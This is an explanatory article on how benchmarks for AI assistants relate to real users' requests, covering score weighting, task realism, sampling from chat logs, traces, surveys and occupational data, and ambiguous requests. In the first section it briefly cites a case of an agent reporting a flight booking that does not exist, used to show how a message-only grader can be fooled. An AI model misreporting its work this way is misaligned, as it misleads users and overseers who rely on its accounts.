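# How benchmarks for AI assistants represent realistic user tasks

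## What a benchmark score says about an assistant's users

An AI assistant is a language model that its developer has trained to respond to requests. A plain language model only continues the text it receives. OpenAI (2024), the developer of ChatGPT, defined the assistant in an early set of rules for its models' behaviour as "the entity that the end user or developer interacts with". People call an assistant an agent when it works over many steps, calling tools such as a browser or a calendar, changing files or accounts, and adapting to what it finds. To do this, the model needs a harness, the software through which it reads files, uses tools and takes action. A test of an agent is therefore a test of the model and harness together, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

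A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers tend to treat those scores as a measure of how well the model will serve its users. Whether this is justified depends on how the tasks relate to what those users ask for.

A user might write to an assistant, "is it worth switching my phone plan? last 3 bills are in the folder, and I need roaming". To turn this request into a benchmark task, a developer has to add a setting and a grader. The setting here is a folder with three bills and some way to look up current prices. The grader is the logic that judges the result. It could be a program that checks whether the assistant named the cheapest plan with roaming, a person, or a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say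 it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, and a grader that checks only the agent's message will wrongly pass the attempt. Because the same model can answer the same request differently each time, developers often run every task several times. In the simplest case, the score is the share of attempts that pass, averaged over all tasks. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, divides an evaluation in much the same way, into a dataset, a "solver" that produces answers and a "scorer".

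### The score as a weighted average

Sort the tasks of a benchmark into kinds, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let w_k stand for the share of benchmark tasks that are of kind k, and s_k for the assistant's success rate on them. The score is then

S = Σ w_k s_k

This is plain arithmetic. It holds for any sorting in which each task belongs to exactly one kind and all tasks count equally. A claim about users has the same form with other weights:

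U = Σ u_k s_k

Here u_k is the share of kind k in the target population, which is all the real requests that the claim is about. The way a benchmark is made does not guarantee that w_k equals u_k. An invented example with two assistants shows what can happen when they differ.

| | Looking up | Comparing | Writing | Benchmark score S | Figure for users U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of benchmark tasks, w_k | 70% | 20% | 10% | | |
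| Share of users' requests, u_k | 30% | 20% | 50% | | |
| Success rate of assistant A | 90% | 60% | 40% | 79% | 59% |
| Success rate of assistant B | 80% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 71% |

Assistant A leads by four points on the benchmark but trails by twelve among users. The grading and all the success rates in the table are correct.

The gap between the two figures, U − S, equals Σ (u_k − w_k) s_k. It is zero when the shares agree or when the assistant succeeds equally often at every kind of task. It cannot exceed the fraction of weight placed on the wrong kinds multiplied by the difference between the assistant's best and worst success rates. In the example, 40% of the weight is on looking up when it should be on writing. A's best and worst success rates differ by 50 points, so its gap can be at most 0.4 × 50 = 20 points, which is also its actual gap. B's differ by 20 points, so its gap can be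 at most 8 points, and the actual gap is 4. A skewed benchmark is therefore less misleading about an assistant whose success rates are similar across kinds of task than about one whose rates vary widely.

The problem is worse when a benchmark omits a kind of task altogether. If this one had no writing tasks, its developer would not know how well A does half of what these users want. Looking up and comparing would contribute 39 points to U, A's figure for users, and writing could contribute anything from 0 to 50, so U could be anywhere from 39% to 89%.

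Adding more tasks of the same sort does not correct a benchmark's mixture of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates two quantities that a single reported percentage tends to blur. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in the set. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set, and it carries more uncertainty because the questions are themselves a selection. In NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. But the larger pool of similar questions keeps the set's own mixture. If 70% of the benchmark's tasks are look-ups, so are 70% of the tasks in the pool, and even a precise estimate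 of generalized accuracy is still an estimate of performance on that mixture.

### Five ways a task can be realistic

The formula for users has a second weak point. It uses s_k, the success rate on benchmark tasks of kind k, which matches the success rate on users' requests of that kind only if the tasks resemble the requests. They can resemble each other in five ways: domain (the subject or area of life), task type (the kind of work the user wants, such as looking up, comparing, planning or writing), wording, setting and standard of success. Here is the phone-plan request next to a version that might appear in an exam.

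| | The user's request | An exam-style version |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Household bills | Household bills |
| Task type | Comparing offers | Comparing offers |
| Wording | "is it worth switching my phone plan?" | "A customer uses 6 GB of data a month. Which plan costs least?" |
| Setting | Three bills, one of them from a month abroad, among other files; current price pages | Prices of plans A, B and C, printed in the question |
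| Standard of success | The user pays less, keeps roaming and can see why | The letter B |

The exam version is realistic only in domain and task type. An assistant that answers B has shown that it can multiply and compare, but not that it would find the right line on a bill or notice that one of the months was unusual.

A task's domain and type determine which kind it belongs to. If a benchmark's mix of domains and types is unrealistic, the shares w_k are distorted, but an evaluator who knows the users' shares can correct this by reweighting. A task's wording, setting and standard of success affect how hard it is and what counts as passing. If these are unrealistic, they distort s_k, which reweighting can't correct.

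Published benchmarks are often realistic in some of these ways and not in others. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) takes its material from public user cases on the internet, sorted into 104 scenarios, so its domains and task types come from real use. It excludes questions that a simple search could answer, although people ask those too. It checks answers by simple string processing, which can confirm a price or a name but can't distinguish a good letter of complaint from a bad one.

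Realistic settings cause problems because the real world changes after a benchmark's release. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes seven recorded failures, 4.7% of the total, to broken tasks. In AssistantBench, a set of research tasks on the open web, agents ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block programs. One task in OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, was impossible on the virtual machine its developers had released. According to the same paper, a solvable task can still be invalid if it does not follow the profession's actual workflow.

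The standard of success is perhaps the hardest of the five to get right. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, after finding a loophole in the booking policy that gave the user a better result than the expected answer. This was a success by the user's standard but perhaps not by the airline's, so benchmark developers have to decide which standard the grader applies.

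Realistic wording can also make a task harder to grade reliably. Anthropic advises developers to write tasks on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict, and to make everything the grader checks clear from the description. Its example is a command-line task from Terminal-Bench that asked the agent to write a script without specifying a file path, although the tests checked for the script at one particular path. This is good advice for getting a stable s_k, but users do leave things out, and a task that spells everything out no longer tests whether the assistant can handle a request like "is it worth switching".

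### History: exam questions, chat logs and agent tasks

Benchmarks began as a way to compare computer hardware. In the 1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a standard evaluation for speech-to-text systems, which let researchers measure small advances as they made them. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, trace the present practice to that evaluation and to similar work at IBM. An early landmark for language models was GLUE (2018), a collection of sentence-classification, paraphrase and inference exercises drawn from books, news and Wikipedia. BIG-Bench and HELM, both from 2022, covered a much wider range of tasks, including mathematics, code and scientific knowledge. But Shen and Guestrin (2025), in *Position*, observe that their short leaderboard versions kept to tasks with a single reference answer and left out creative tasks with many good answers.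 Reiter (2025), in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, complained that very few people use language models to solve the mathematics problems in GSM8K or the science questions in GPQA, with software development as the exception among the standard subjects. Settling this claim about u_k requires usage data.

Chat logs supplied prompts in users' own words, which earlier benchmarks had lacked. In 2023 and 2024 researchers collected LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-1M, two large public sets of conversations that users had agreed to share, and the website Chatbot Arena let visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts. Agent benchmarks from the same years added settings far more realistic than an exam. *ShellBench* (2026), a newer benchmark of everyday tasks, gives the sizes of four of them: 466 questions in GAIA, which need browsing, files or several steps of reasoning; 812 tasks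 in WebArena, on self-hosted copies of shopping, forum, code and map sites; 369 in OSWorld; and 214 in AssistantBench. Programs still did most of the grading, by comparing a short answer with the expected one or inspecting the final state of a site or machine.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the problem of unsupported scores long before computer scientists did, because nobody can observe a personality directly to check a questionnaire's result. They use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, treats this as a property of the interpretation people attach to a score, so the same score can support one claim and fail to support another. The chapter gives the hypothetical example of a coding benchmark whose makers scraped it from a popular tutorial site. The scores and rankings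 barely change between runs, but the top models are the ones whose training data included the site. The benchmark measures memory for particular solutions, which nobody could tell from the scores alone.

Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy in September 2024. They found that a low benchmark score could be enough to stop a deployment, but a high score was not enough to secure one. Interviewees who worked on products and policy often found benchmarks too different from actual use and turned to internal tests or other evaluations. The sample was small and entirely from the United States, so it cannot show how common this was.

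A benchmark's label, such as "reasoning", is a poor guide to what its scores are evidence of. If labels are valid, benchmarks with the same label should agree with each other more than with benchmarks that have a different one. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 benchmarks and 53 models. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, the model rankings on two benchmarks with different labels were often as closely correlated as the rankings on two with the same label. In some cases, a shared design feature, such as the format of the score, predicted agreement better than a shared subject did.

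The same result may also be good news for people who pick an assistant from a leaderboard. If benchmarks for different capabilities rank models in much the same order, the shares w_k may matter little for choosing the best model, even if they matter for predicting how often it will succeed. But Desai and colleagues left out every benchmark that needed human graders or more than one turn of conversation, and much of what users want from an assistant falls into those two groups.

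*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on how benchmark developers choose their tasks. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, selected by keyword, automated screening and manual screening from 46,114 papers at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so the review omits later benchmarks. It also excludes benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review.

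Fewer than 10% of the 445 benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. A benchmark could use more than one type of task: 32.3% used partly real tasks, such as real people's shopping requests carried out on a mock website, 36.9% used exam-style tasks and similar stand-ins, and 40.7% used artificial tasks. Exact matching against a fixed answer was a metric in 81.3% of the benchmarks.

Of the benchmarks, 12.3% relied solely on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever dataset is at hand, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. (Elsewhere the paper gives 27.0% as the total, so the true total is uncertain.) A benchmark built this way has the same mix of items as its source, and the same quirks. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on it would not predict how the model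 handles larger numbers.

More than half of the benchmarks (55.2%) used at least some targeted sampling, in which the developers define a space of tasks and pick items from across it. This can leave few categories empty, but the developers decide what share of the items each category gets. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 7.0% used only random sampling. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement), so these percentages are too uncertain to support an argument that depends on a difference of a few points.

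Even the 17.1% overstates how often benchmarks represent users' requests. Random sampling makes w_k approach the shares in the collection the developers draw from, and in one of the review's examples that collection was informal text from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. The benchmark's shares approach the users' shares only when the collection consists of users' requests, and the companies that run the assistants hold most records of those requests.

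## Finding out what users ask for

A developer who wants a benchmark's mix of tasks to match users' requests needs a record of those requests or a substitute for one. Before choosing a record, the developer has to decide whose requests to count and what unit to count them in.

"Users" can mean very different groups: the people who pay for an assistant, everyone who has tried it, or everyone it might one day help. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a study of card payments by 174 million consumers, found that about 2.9% of US consumers were paying for at least one major AI service in April 2026. Younger and higher-income people were the most likely to pay. A benchmark that draws its tasks only from subscribers' requests leaves out everyone else, including people who use the free version of the same product.

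### Messages, users, hours or money

Suppose 100 people use an assistant for a week. Ninety of them send 10 messages each, of which 70% are look-ups, 20% are about paperwork and 10% are about code. The other ten are programmers who send 210 messages each, of which 80% are about code, 10% are look-ups and 10% are about paperwork. The developer can calculate each task's share of all 3,000 messages, or calculate the shares for each person and average them, so that everyone counts equally.

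Weighting requests by hours or money requires further assumptions. This example assumes that a coding request would take the user 10 minutes without the assistant, and that users would pay $2 for help with it. The figures are 2 minutes and 10 cents for a look-up, and 30 minutes and $10 for a piece of paperwork. The last column of the table gives the overall success rate of an assistant that succeeds at 90% of coding requests, 70% of look-ups and 30% of paperwork.

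| Unit | Code | Look-ups | Paperwork | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 59% | 28% | 13% | 77% |
| Users, each counted once | 17% | 64% | 19% | 66% |
| Hours | 57% | 5% | 38% | 66% |
| Money | 47% | 1% | 52% | 59% |

The rows all cover the same assistant. Ten people send 70% of the messages, so the first row mostly describes those ten. That row still suits a company that wants to know how often its assistant gives good replies, but a claim about the typical user needs the second row. Hours and money better reflect how much the assistant helps people, but chat logs don't record either, so someone has to estimate them.

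*What is Generative AI Worth?*, a working paper with results from 2025 and 2026, used choice experiments to estimate how much US adults would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the mean was $124.50 and the median was $11.40. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which published the paper, takes this gap as a sign that a small number of users get outsized value. These people are the equivalent of heavy users in dollar terms, and weighting a benchmark by dollars would tilt it towards what they do.

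### Providers' own records

A company can count every request made to its own assistant, including those from people who would never fill in a survey, but outsiders usually get a summary. *ShellBench* cites a study of ChatGPT's consumers which found that a growing share of their messages were unrelated to work. It also cites figures that Meta published in October 2026 for its assistant Muse, which more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up within six weeks of launch. Shopping was the most common use, and users frequently connected their email and calendars.

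A developer can learn from findings like these that office work and exam questions are not enough. The findings do not supply the shares u_k, because "most common" could mean 15% of requests or 60%. Even a full set of percentages can be insufficient if the provider sorts requests by domain in one table and by task type in another. If 25% of requests are about money and 20% are for a piece of writing, anywhere from none to 20% of all requests could be for writing about money. The developer needs a single table that sorts requests by both domain and task type, since an assistant may be good at writing and at questions about money but bad at writing letters that dispute a bank charge.

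Usage also depends on what the assistant can already do. Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) argue in *LifeVal* that adoption often lags behind a model's abilities, and that usage figures miss tasks people do not think to ask for. If an assistant is bad at tax forms, for example, people may stop using it for them. A benchmark weighted by usage would then give tax forms little weight, and a later model that can fill them in would get hardly any credit for it.

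### Public chat logs

Anyone can reclassify the requests in public chat logs, but the people who made them are an unusual group. WildChat found its users by offering free use of OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from visitors to Chatbot Arena and to a demonstration of Vicuna, an early open model. Many of these visitors were probably trying out a chatbot rather than relying on one. The chatbots also could not book or pay for anything, so the logs are a poor guide to how often people would want that.

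WildBench (2024) selected 1,024 tasks from the WildChat log, which provided real wording and a variety of subjects that would have been hard to invent. To separate strong models from weak ones, it filtered out requests that language models had rated as easy. This is sensible for ranking models, but it makes the benchmark a poor estimate of how often an assistant succeeds, because users still make easy requests and the selected tasks no longer match the proportions in the log.

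### Traces from personal assistants

A trace is a record of a session with an assistant, and can include both questions and requests to act on the user's files and accounts. *ShellBench* turns 10,456,576 requests from the traces of personal assistants into 100 tasks in two stages, the first of which is automatic.

They first converted each request into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then applied K-means clustering, which places K centres among the embeddings and assigns each request to the nearest one. The method moves the centres and reassigns the requests until the total squared distance between requests and their centres stops falling. The developer chooses K, and the method produces K clusters even if the requests don't naturally form that many groups.

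The ShellBench developers kept the 250 largest clusters and used the model GPT-6.1 Sol to check whether 100 requests from each belonged together. The model accepted 233 clusters and wrote a short description of a typical scenario for each. The check covered at most 25,000 requests, about 0.24% of the total.

A human developer then received a scenario and invented a setting for it, with realistic files and simulated applications. A program checked the setting for realism, and two annotators accepted or rejected it. The same developer then wrote the full task. An automated review assessed the task's difficulty and fairness using trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and two senior reviewers each had to approve the task. The project permanently dropped any task that was rejected more than three times.

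The share of requests left out by keeping only the largest clusters depends on how many clusters there were and how quickly their sizes fell off. If the second-largest cluster were half the size of the largest, the third-largest a third of the size, and so on, the top 250 of 1,000 clusters would hold 81.5% of the requests, and the top 250 of 10,000 would hold 62%. If all clusters were the same size, the top 250 of 1,000 would hold 25%. These cases are invented, but they show that the 250 largest clusters could hold most of the requests or only a minority.

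Keeping only the 250 largest clusters can also remove a common task type if its examples are scattered across clusters. For example, people write complaints to landlords, airlines, schools and phone companies. If the embeddings group requests mainly by subject, each kind of complaint may form its own small cluster or fall at the edge of a larger one about flights or rent. The small clusters would then miss the top 250, even though complaints as a whole might be among the most frequent requests. A developer can check for this by sampling a few hundred requests at random from the discarded clusters and sorting them by task type.

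A developer can roughly cover the discarded part with only a few tasks. Suppose it holds 18% of requests, and the developer fills 18 of 100 tasks with requests picked at random from it. With so few tasks, the success rate on that part has a standard error of up to about 12 percentage points. This adds only about 2 points of uncertainty to the overall figure, because the part carries 18% of the weight. If the developer leaves these requests out, the uncertainty is 18 points.

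Not all of the surviving clusters get a task either. At most 100 of the 233 scenarios can have their own, and only those for which someone managed to build a setting that passed review do. Each task counts equally in the score, whether its cluster held 300,000 requests or 10,000. Weighting tasks by cluster size would fix this, but the ShellBench developers cannot release the dataset or its aggregate statistics for privacy reasons, so outside readers cannot reweight the benchmark or check what the clustering left out.

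The users in the dataset chose to share their traces for research, and the organisers asked them not to disclose private information. These conditions are reasonable, but they probably reduce the number of requests about illness, debt and family trouble, which are among the things a personal assistant might help with most.

### Surveys of time and of wants

A survey can reach people who do not use an assistant, and can ask about help they have never requested. OpenAI took this route with LifeVal, a benchmark of 169 everyday tasks that it announced on 2 November 2026. Yang and colleagues started from two sets of data on how people spend their days: the American Time Use Survey, with 7,700 respondents, and the Multinational Time Use Study, a database covering 25 countries, with 8,782. These supplied the list of activities. (How recent the American data are is unclear, since the paper dates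 them to 2024 in one place and says in another that they end in 2021.)

To weight unpaid activities, Yang and colleagues asked people to put a price on help. They decided against using the time people spend on each activity because an assistant cannot sleep or eat for anyone, while choosing health insurance takes little time and can matter a great deal. They think wages multiplied by hours give a fair approximation of value for paid work, but people earn no wage for sorting out their own insurance.

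Respondents imagined a digital assistant that knows their preferences, makes no mistakes and does no physical work. For each of up to 30 activities, they stated the most they would have paid for its help over all of 2025. Recruiters aimed to match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and income, and 3,837 people completed the survey. Only 1,826 answered all five comprehension and attention questions correctly, and the researchers discarded the other 2,011 responses. People who fail such questions may well differ from people who pass, so the match with the US population is less certain. OpenAI's announcement gave the number of respondents as 3,995, according to Park (2026), in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a post on a Korean developers' forum.

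For each activity, Yang and colleagues computed a winsorized mean to limit the influence of extreme answers. They lowered every answer above the 95th percentile to that percentile, then averaged all the answers, including zeros. If fifteen people answered $0, four answered $50 and one answered $5,000, the plain mean would be $260. The 95th percentile, by the interpolation rule the researchers used, would be $297.50. Lowering the largest answer to that amount would reduce the mean to about $25, but that one person would still account for about 60% of the total. The activity would get a positive weight even though most respondents would pay nothing.

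The next step turned the averages into numbers of tasks. If v_k is the average for activity k, its target was

n_k = ⌊800 · v_k / Σ v_j⌋

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Any activity with less than 1/800 of the total value therefore got no tasks at all. This left 148 activities with a combined target of 702 tasks. The published results cover 169 tasks, which is too few to follow the targets closely. One task for each of the 148 activities would leave 21 to express all the differences in value between them. OpenAI's score gives every task equal weight, so the survey influences the score only through how many tasks of each sort made it into the final set.

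Yang and colleagues also scaled the answers up to the whole country. These are the six largest of their 14 broad categories:

| Category | US value per year, billions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Household activities and services | 505 | 29% |
| Caring for and helping others | 329 | 19% |
| Personal care, including health services, banking and buying a home | 239 | 14% |
| Education | 190 | 11% |
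| Volunteer activities | 100 | 6% |
| Consumer purchases | 81 | 5% |
| The other eight categories | 302 | 17% |

Shopping is the most common use of Muse, but it belongs to a category with 5% of the stated value. The two figures come from different people and different products, but they show how much a benchmark based on requests could differ from one based on stated value.

Volunteering ranks above shopping, a surprising result that may come from how the totals are calculated. Each category's value is the sum of the average values for its detailed activities. Respondents priced each activity separately, without a total budget. Someone who would pay $50 a year for help with all their shopping might also offer $50 each for help with groceries, clothes and comparing prices. A category can therefore rank higher just because the survey's classification divides it into more activities.

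The same thing may inflate the total. The averages add up to about $6,360 per person per year. The Stanford estimate of what people would want to be paid to give up their present chatbots has a mean of about $1,500 a year and a median of $137. A perfect assistant would be worth more than today's chatbots, so this comparison does not refute the survey. A benchmark needs only the proportions to be right. Yang and colleagues compared their ranking with household spending, wages in related occupations and how people report feeling during each activity, and found only a moderate relationship (R² of about 0.4). They think willingness to pay captures something that those measures miss, but noise in the answers would also produce a moderate relationship, and the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

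To turn a priced activity such as "financial management" into a message with files attached, OpenAI used people who had done the task in their own lives several times and had lived with the results for over a year. They replaced identifying details with invented ones, shared their real ChatGPT histories and wrote the grading rubric for their own task, because only the person concerned knows which outcome turned out well. That is a good reason to have them write the rubrics, but their experience makes their requests less representative. Someone who has found childcare several times knows what to ask for, while many of the parents who most need help are looking for the first time.

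OpenAI tested five of its own models. Park extracted the scores from the announcement's charts, and they rise from 49.3% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to 73.0%, 77.4%, 80.0% and finally 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. These are average rewards, not the percentage of tasks completed. A GPT-5.6 model did the grading. On 30 tasks that human trainers also graded, its average grade was 84.2%, close to the trainers' 83.6%. Park found no public version of the task set, so other companies cannot run their models on it. The examples OpenAI showed include an application for food assistance in Texas and a search for a home in a Pennsylvania county. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a US survey in English may under-represent tasks that are common elsewhere.

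### Occupational statistics

Official statistics already describe what people do in paid work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used them to build *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. They chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. The tasks cover most of the work activities that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for those occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. *ShellBench* reports that the set contains 1,320 tasks, an average of 30 per occupation.

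OpenAI justified basing tasks on the work people do in the economy, rather than on usage data, by noting that major technologies such as the internet and smartphones took more than a decade to spread widely after their invention. Lawyers' requests today would mostly show what early adopters have tried, while a list of lawyers' activities also includes work that nobody has given to AI yet.

Such a list also has omissions. Gross domestic product leaves out unpaid work, so it doesn't count the evening a parent spends on a school application. The weights are also coarse. If each occupation has about 30 tasks and every task counts equally, an occupation with 50,000 workers influences the score as much as one with two million. A developer can correct this by using published employment and wage figures to weight each occupation's success rate by its total wage bill. It is harder to correct for the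 difference between what professionals do and what they would delegate. A nurse's work includes many tasks that no AI assistant can do and some that the nurse would not want it to do.

Benchmark tasks can also differ from real ones in form. According to Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar*, OpenAI conceded that real tasks are rarely "clearly defined with a prompt and reference files".

### How users word their requests

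A developer can get the shares right and still write requests that no user would send. The finished requests in ShellBench range from 16 to 70 words, with a median of 43. The phone-plan request in the previous section has 18. The extra words often make grading possible. In 77 of the 100 tasks, for example, the request asks the assistant to name the files it used so that the grader can check them. Some users want to know this, but surely fewer than three-quarters do.

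Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, measured what happens when a request is ambiguous or incomplete. They adapted 48 tasks, mostly command-line and office-style work with checkable results, and wrote each one in seven versions. One version gives all the necessary information. In the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file becomes a request for a suitable summary of the file, or one that names the file without saying what to produce. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

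Huang and colleagues separately scored completion (whether the agent produced the intended result) and compliance (whether it followed all of the task's rules). Unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points compared with the full version. When the context was unclear, agents used an average of 66,600 more tokens (the units of text in which models read and write) without succeeding more often. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0 points. The user then receives finished work and may not notice that the assistant opened something it should have left alone.

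Some of that 73-point fall follows from the design. The grader enforced the original rules even in versions that no longer stated them, and the developers had supplied tools that broke those rules. Whether it is fair to fail an assistant for breaking an unstated rule probably depends on the rule. People do expect an assistant to respect limits they never spelled out, and it should not need to be told to stay out of a file of passwords. But it can't guess that a particular folder belongs to a colleague.

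The fall in completion needs similar care, because nobody answered the agents' questions, and an agent that stopped to ask what the user meant counted as not having finished. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same agent's average result on the full version. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs when it has all the information. When the goal is missing, it asks a question in half the runs, which count as failures, and succeeds in 20% of the rest. Its measured success is 10%, and the estimate with answers is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%. If a rule is missing instead, the agent has no reason to suspect that one exists, so it asks in perhaps 5% of runs, and answers can raise its success by at most 4 points. The actual results followed this pattern, with clarification mostly recovering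 unfinished work and leaving most of the rule-breaking in place.

The gaps also changed how the systems ranked. Those that led on fully specified tasks did not always lead when information was missing, so a developer who tidies up users' requests may recommend the wrong assistant. But Huang and colleagues wrote the gaps themselves, with help from a language model, so their results show how much harm each kind of gap can do, but not how often users leave such gaps.

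In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often users in WildChat depart from ideal behaviour. They drew 1,000 English conversations at random from those with GPT-4 or a more advanced model, and had GPT-5.4 assign each to one of seven types of user behaviour. One type is ideal, rational behaviour. The other six are leaving out necessary information, giving too much information, making up details, switching goals, setting contradictory conditions, and being impatient or hostile. GPT-5.4 put 22.6% of the conversations in one of these six types. Leaving out information was the most common, followed by giving too much information and making up details.

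The 22.6% has a sampling error of about 2.6 percentage points either way. The labels are a larger source of doubt, since a different model or a human reader might classify some requests differently. Unclear requests are a bigger problem for an assistant that acts than for a chatbot. A chatbot asked for "a poem for my sister" can write one and revise it afterwards, but an assistant told to "book the usual place" has to know which place before it spends money.

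Yang, Xu and colleagues then built RUT-Bench, a set of 1,638 test items in which a simulated user talks to an assistant that has tools. They first generated conversations with well-behaved users, then rewrote them to add the six kinds of difficult behaviour. The set includes both kinds of user. None of the 19 models they tested succeeded on more than 40% of all the items, and nearly all did worse with difficult users. The underlying requests come from three datasets about tool use rather than from WildChat, and the researchers removed requests that need no contact with an outside system, such as factual questions.

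The unclear requests in RUT-Bench are also milder than those in AM-Bench. Yang, Xu and colleagues regenerated any conversation in which the assistant could not infer the user's intention and the necessary details from what the user had said so far. In AM-Bench, the missing detail may not be available anywhere. A developer should distinguish these cases when writing tasks, because an assistant should infer details when it can and ask the user only when it can't.

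LifeVal covers a third case, in which the missing detail is somewhere in the user's history. Its task writers supplied their past ChatGPT conversations and a separate note with any other facts the assistant would need. For rubric items that depended only on the note, the success rate was 55.8%. It fell to 41.5% when the researchers moved those facts into the past conversations. Real users do not prepare such notes, so the lower figure is probably closer to what they would experience.

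A developer can account for how users word their requests by writing each task twice, once in full and once as a user might send it, and weighting the two versions by how often each occurs. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 70% of the full versions and 40% of the incomplete ones. If 22.6% of requests are incomplete, a rough estimate based on WildChat, the assistant's combined success rate is 0.774 × 70% + 0.226 × 40%, or about 63%. If half of the target users' requests are incomplete, the rate is 55%.

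## Measuring which topics and task types benchmarks cover

A developer with a record of users' requests can compare it with the tasks in a benchmark. The developer first chooses a set of categories, such as domains or task types, and uses them to label both the benchmark tasks and a sample of the real requests. After checking some of the labels by hand, the developer compares each category's share of the two sets.

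The categories should separate requests on which an assistant is likely to perform differently. Shen and Guestrin cite an early analysis of Chatbot Arena in which a version of GPT-4 won 96.7% of its comparisons on Python programming but only 53.5% on movie recommendations. A single category for "questions" would hide that difference. The categories should also come from a source other than the benchmark, because a list based on the benchmark's own tasks would not cover the requests that the benchmark leaves out.

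### Coverage and distance

Coverage is the share of categories that contain at least one benchmark task. Representativeness is how closely each category's share of benchmark tasks matches its share of users' requests. A benchmark can have full coverage and still be unrepresentative if most of its tasks fall into categories that users rarely ask about.

| | Coding | Finding information | Writing and advice |
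|---|---|---|---|
| Share of benchmark tasks | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of users' requests | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Difference in points | 50 | 10 | 40 |

Every category contains some tasks, so coverage is 100%. A common measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D = ½ Σ |w_k − u_k| = ½ (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.5

D is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the benchmark and the users have no category in common. Here, half of the benchmark's weight would have to move to other categories to match the users' shares, so D is 0.5. The gap between an assistant's benchmark score S and its figure for users U is at most D times the spread in its success rates across categories.

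Both measures depend on how fine the categories are. Suppose the developer splits the information category into facts and practical instructions. The benchmark's 30% is all facts, while the users' 40% is 10% facts and 30% instructions. Coverage falls to three categories out of four, and D rises to 0.7. Splitting a category never lowers D, so distances from studies that use different categories are not comparable.

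Chance also adds to the distance. If the developer drew 100 tasks at random from these users' requests, D would still average about 0.05 over the three categories, and about 0.19 over 25 equally common ones. With many categories, a benchmark can therefore look unrepresentative just because it has few tasks.

Labelling errors distort the measured shares of rare categories the most. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tasks are about law, and a model labels 9 of them correctly but also gives the law label to 20 of the other 990. About 98% of its labels are correct, but the measured share of law is 2.9% instead of 1%. A hand check of the labels should therefore include extra tasks from the small categories, and it should cover the users' requests as well as the benchmark.

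### Agent benchmarks and US employment

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the work people do in 1,016 US occupations. It classifies work by domain and by skill, using categories from O*NET, a US government database of occupations and what they involve. The domains are 23 job families, such as management and legal work, which are divided into occupations and specific tasks. The 41 skills include getting information and working with computers. The number of workers and median salary for each occupation come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

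Wang and colleagues labelled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. They sampled each large benchmark in batches of five tasks until further batches added few new categories, and usually kept about 300 tasks. This preserves coverage of the categories but changes each benchmark's share of the tasks. Three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) hold 68% of all the tasks but only 14% of the sample. This is sensible because a benchmark with 20,000 similar tasks is not a hundred times as important as one with 200, but the shares they report describe the sample, not the full set.

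GPT-5 read each task's instructions and listed every domain and skill involved. It found at least one valid domain for 91.2% of the examples and at least one valid skill for 95.5%. The paper gives two different accounts of the manual check. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 examples, and agreement was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. In the appendix, three annotators reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark, and agreement was 92% and 93%.

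One disputed example was a request to build a music recommendation system, which could belong to media or to computing. Such cases can affect the main result, because computing gets a larger share if annotators label tasks by what the agent does than if they label them by what the output is for.

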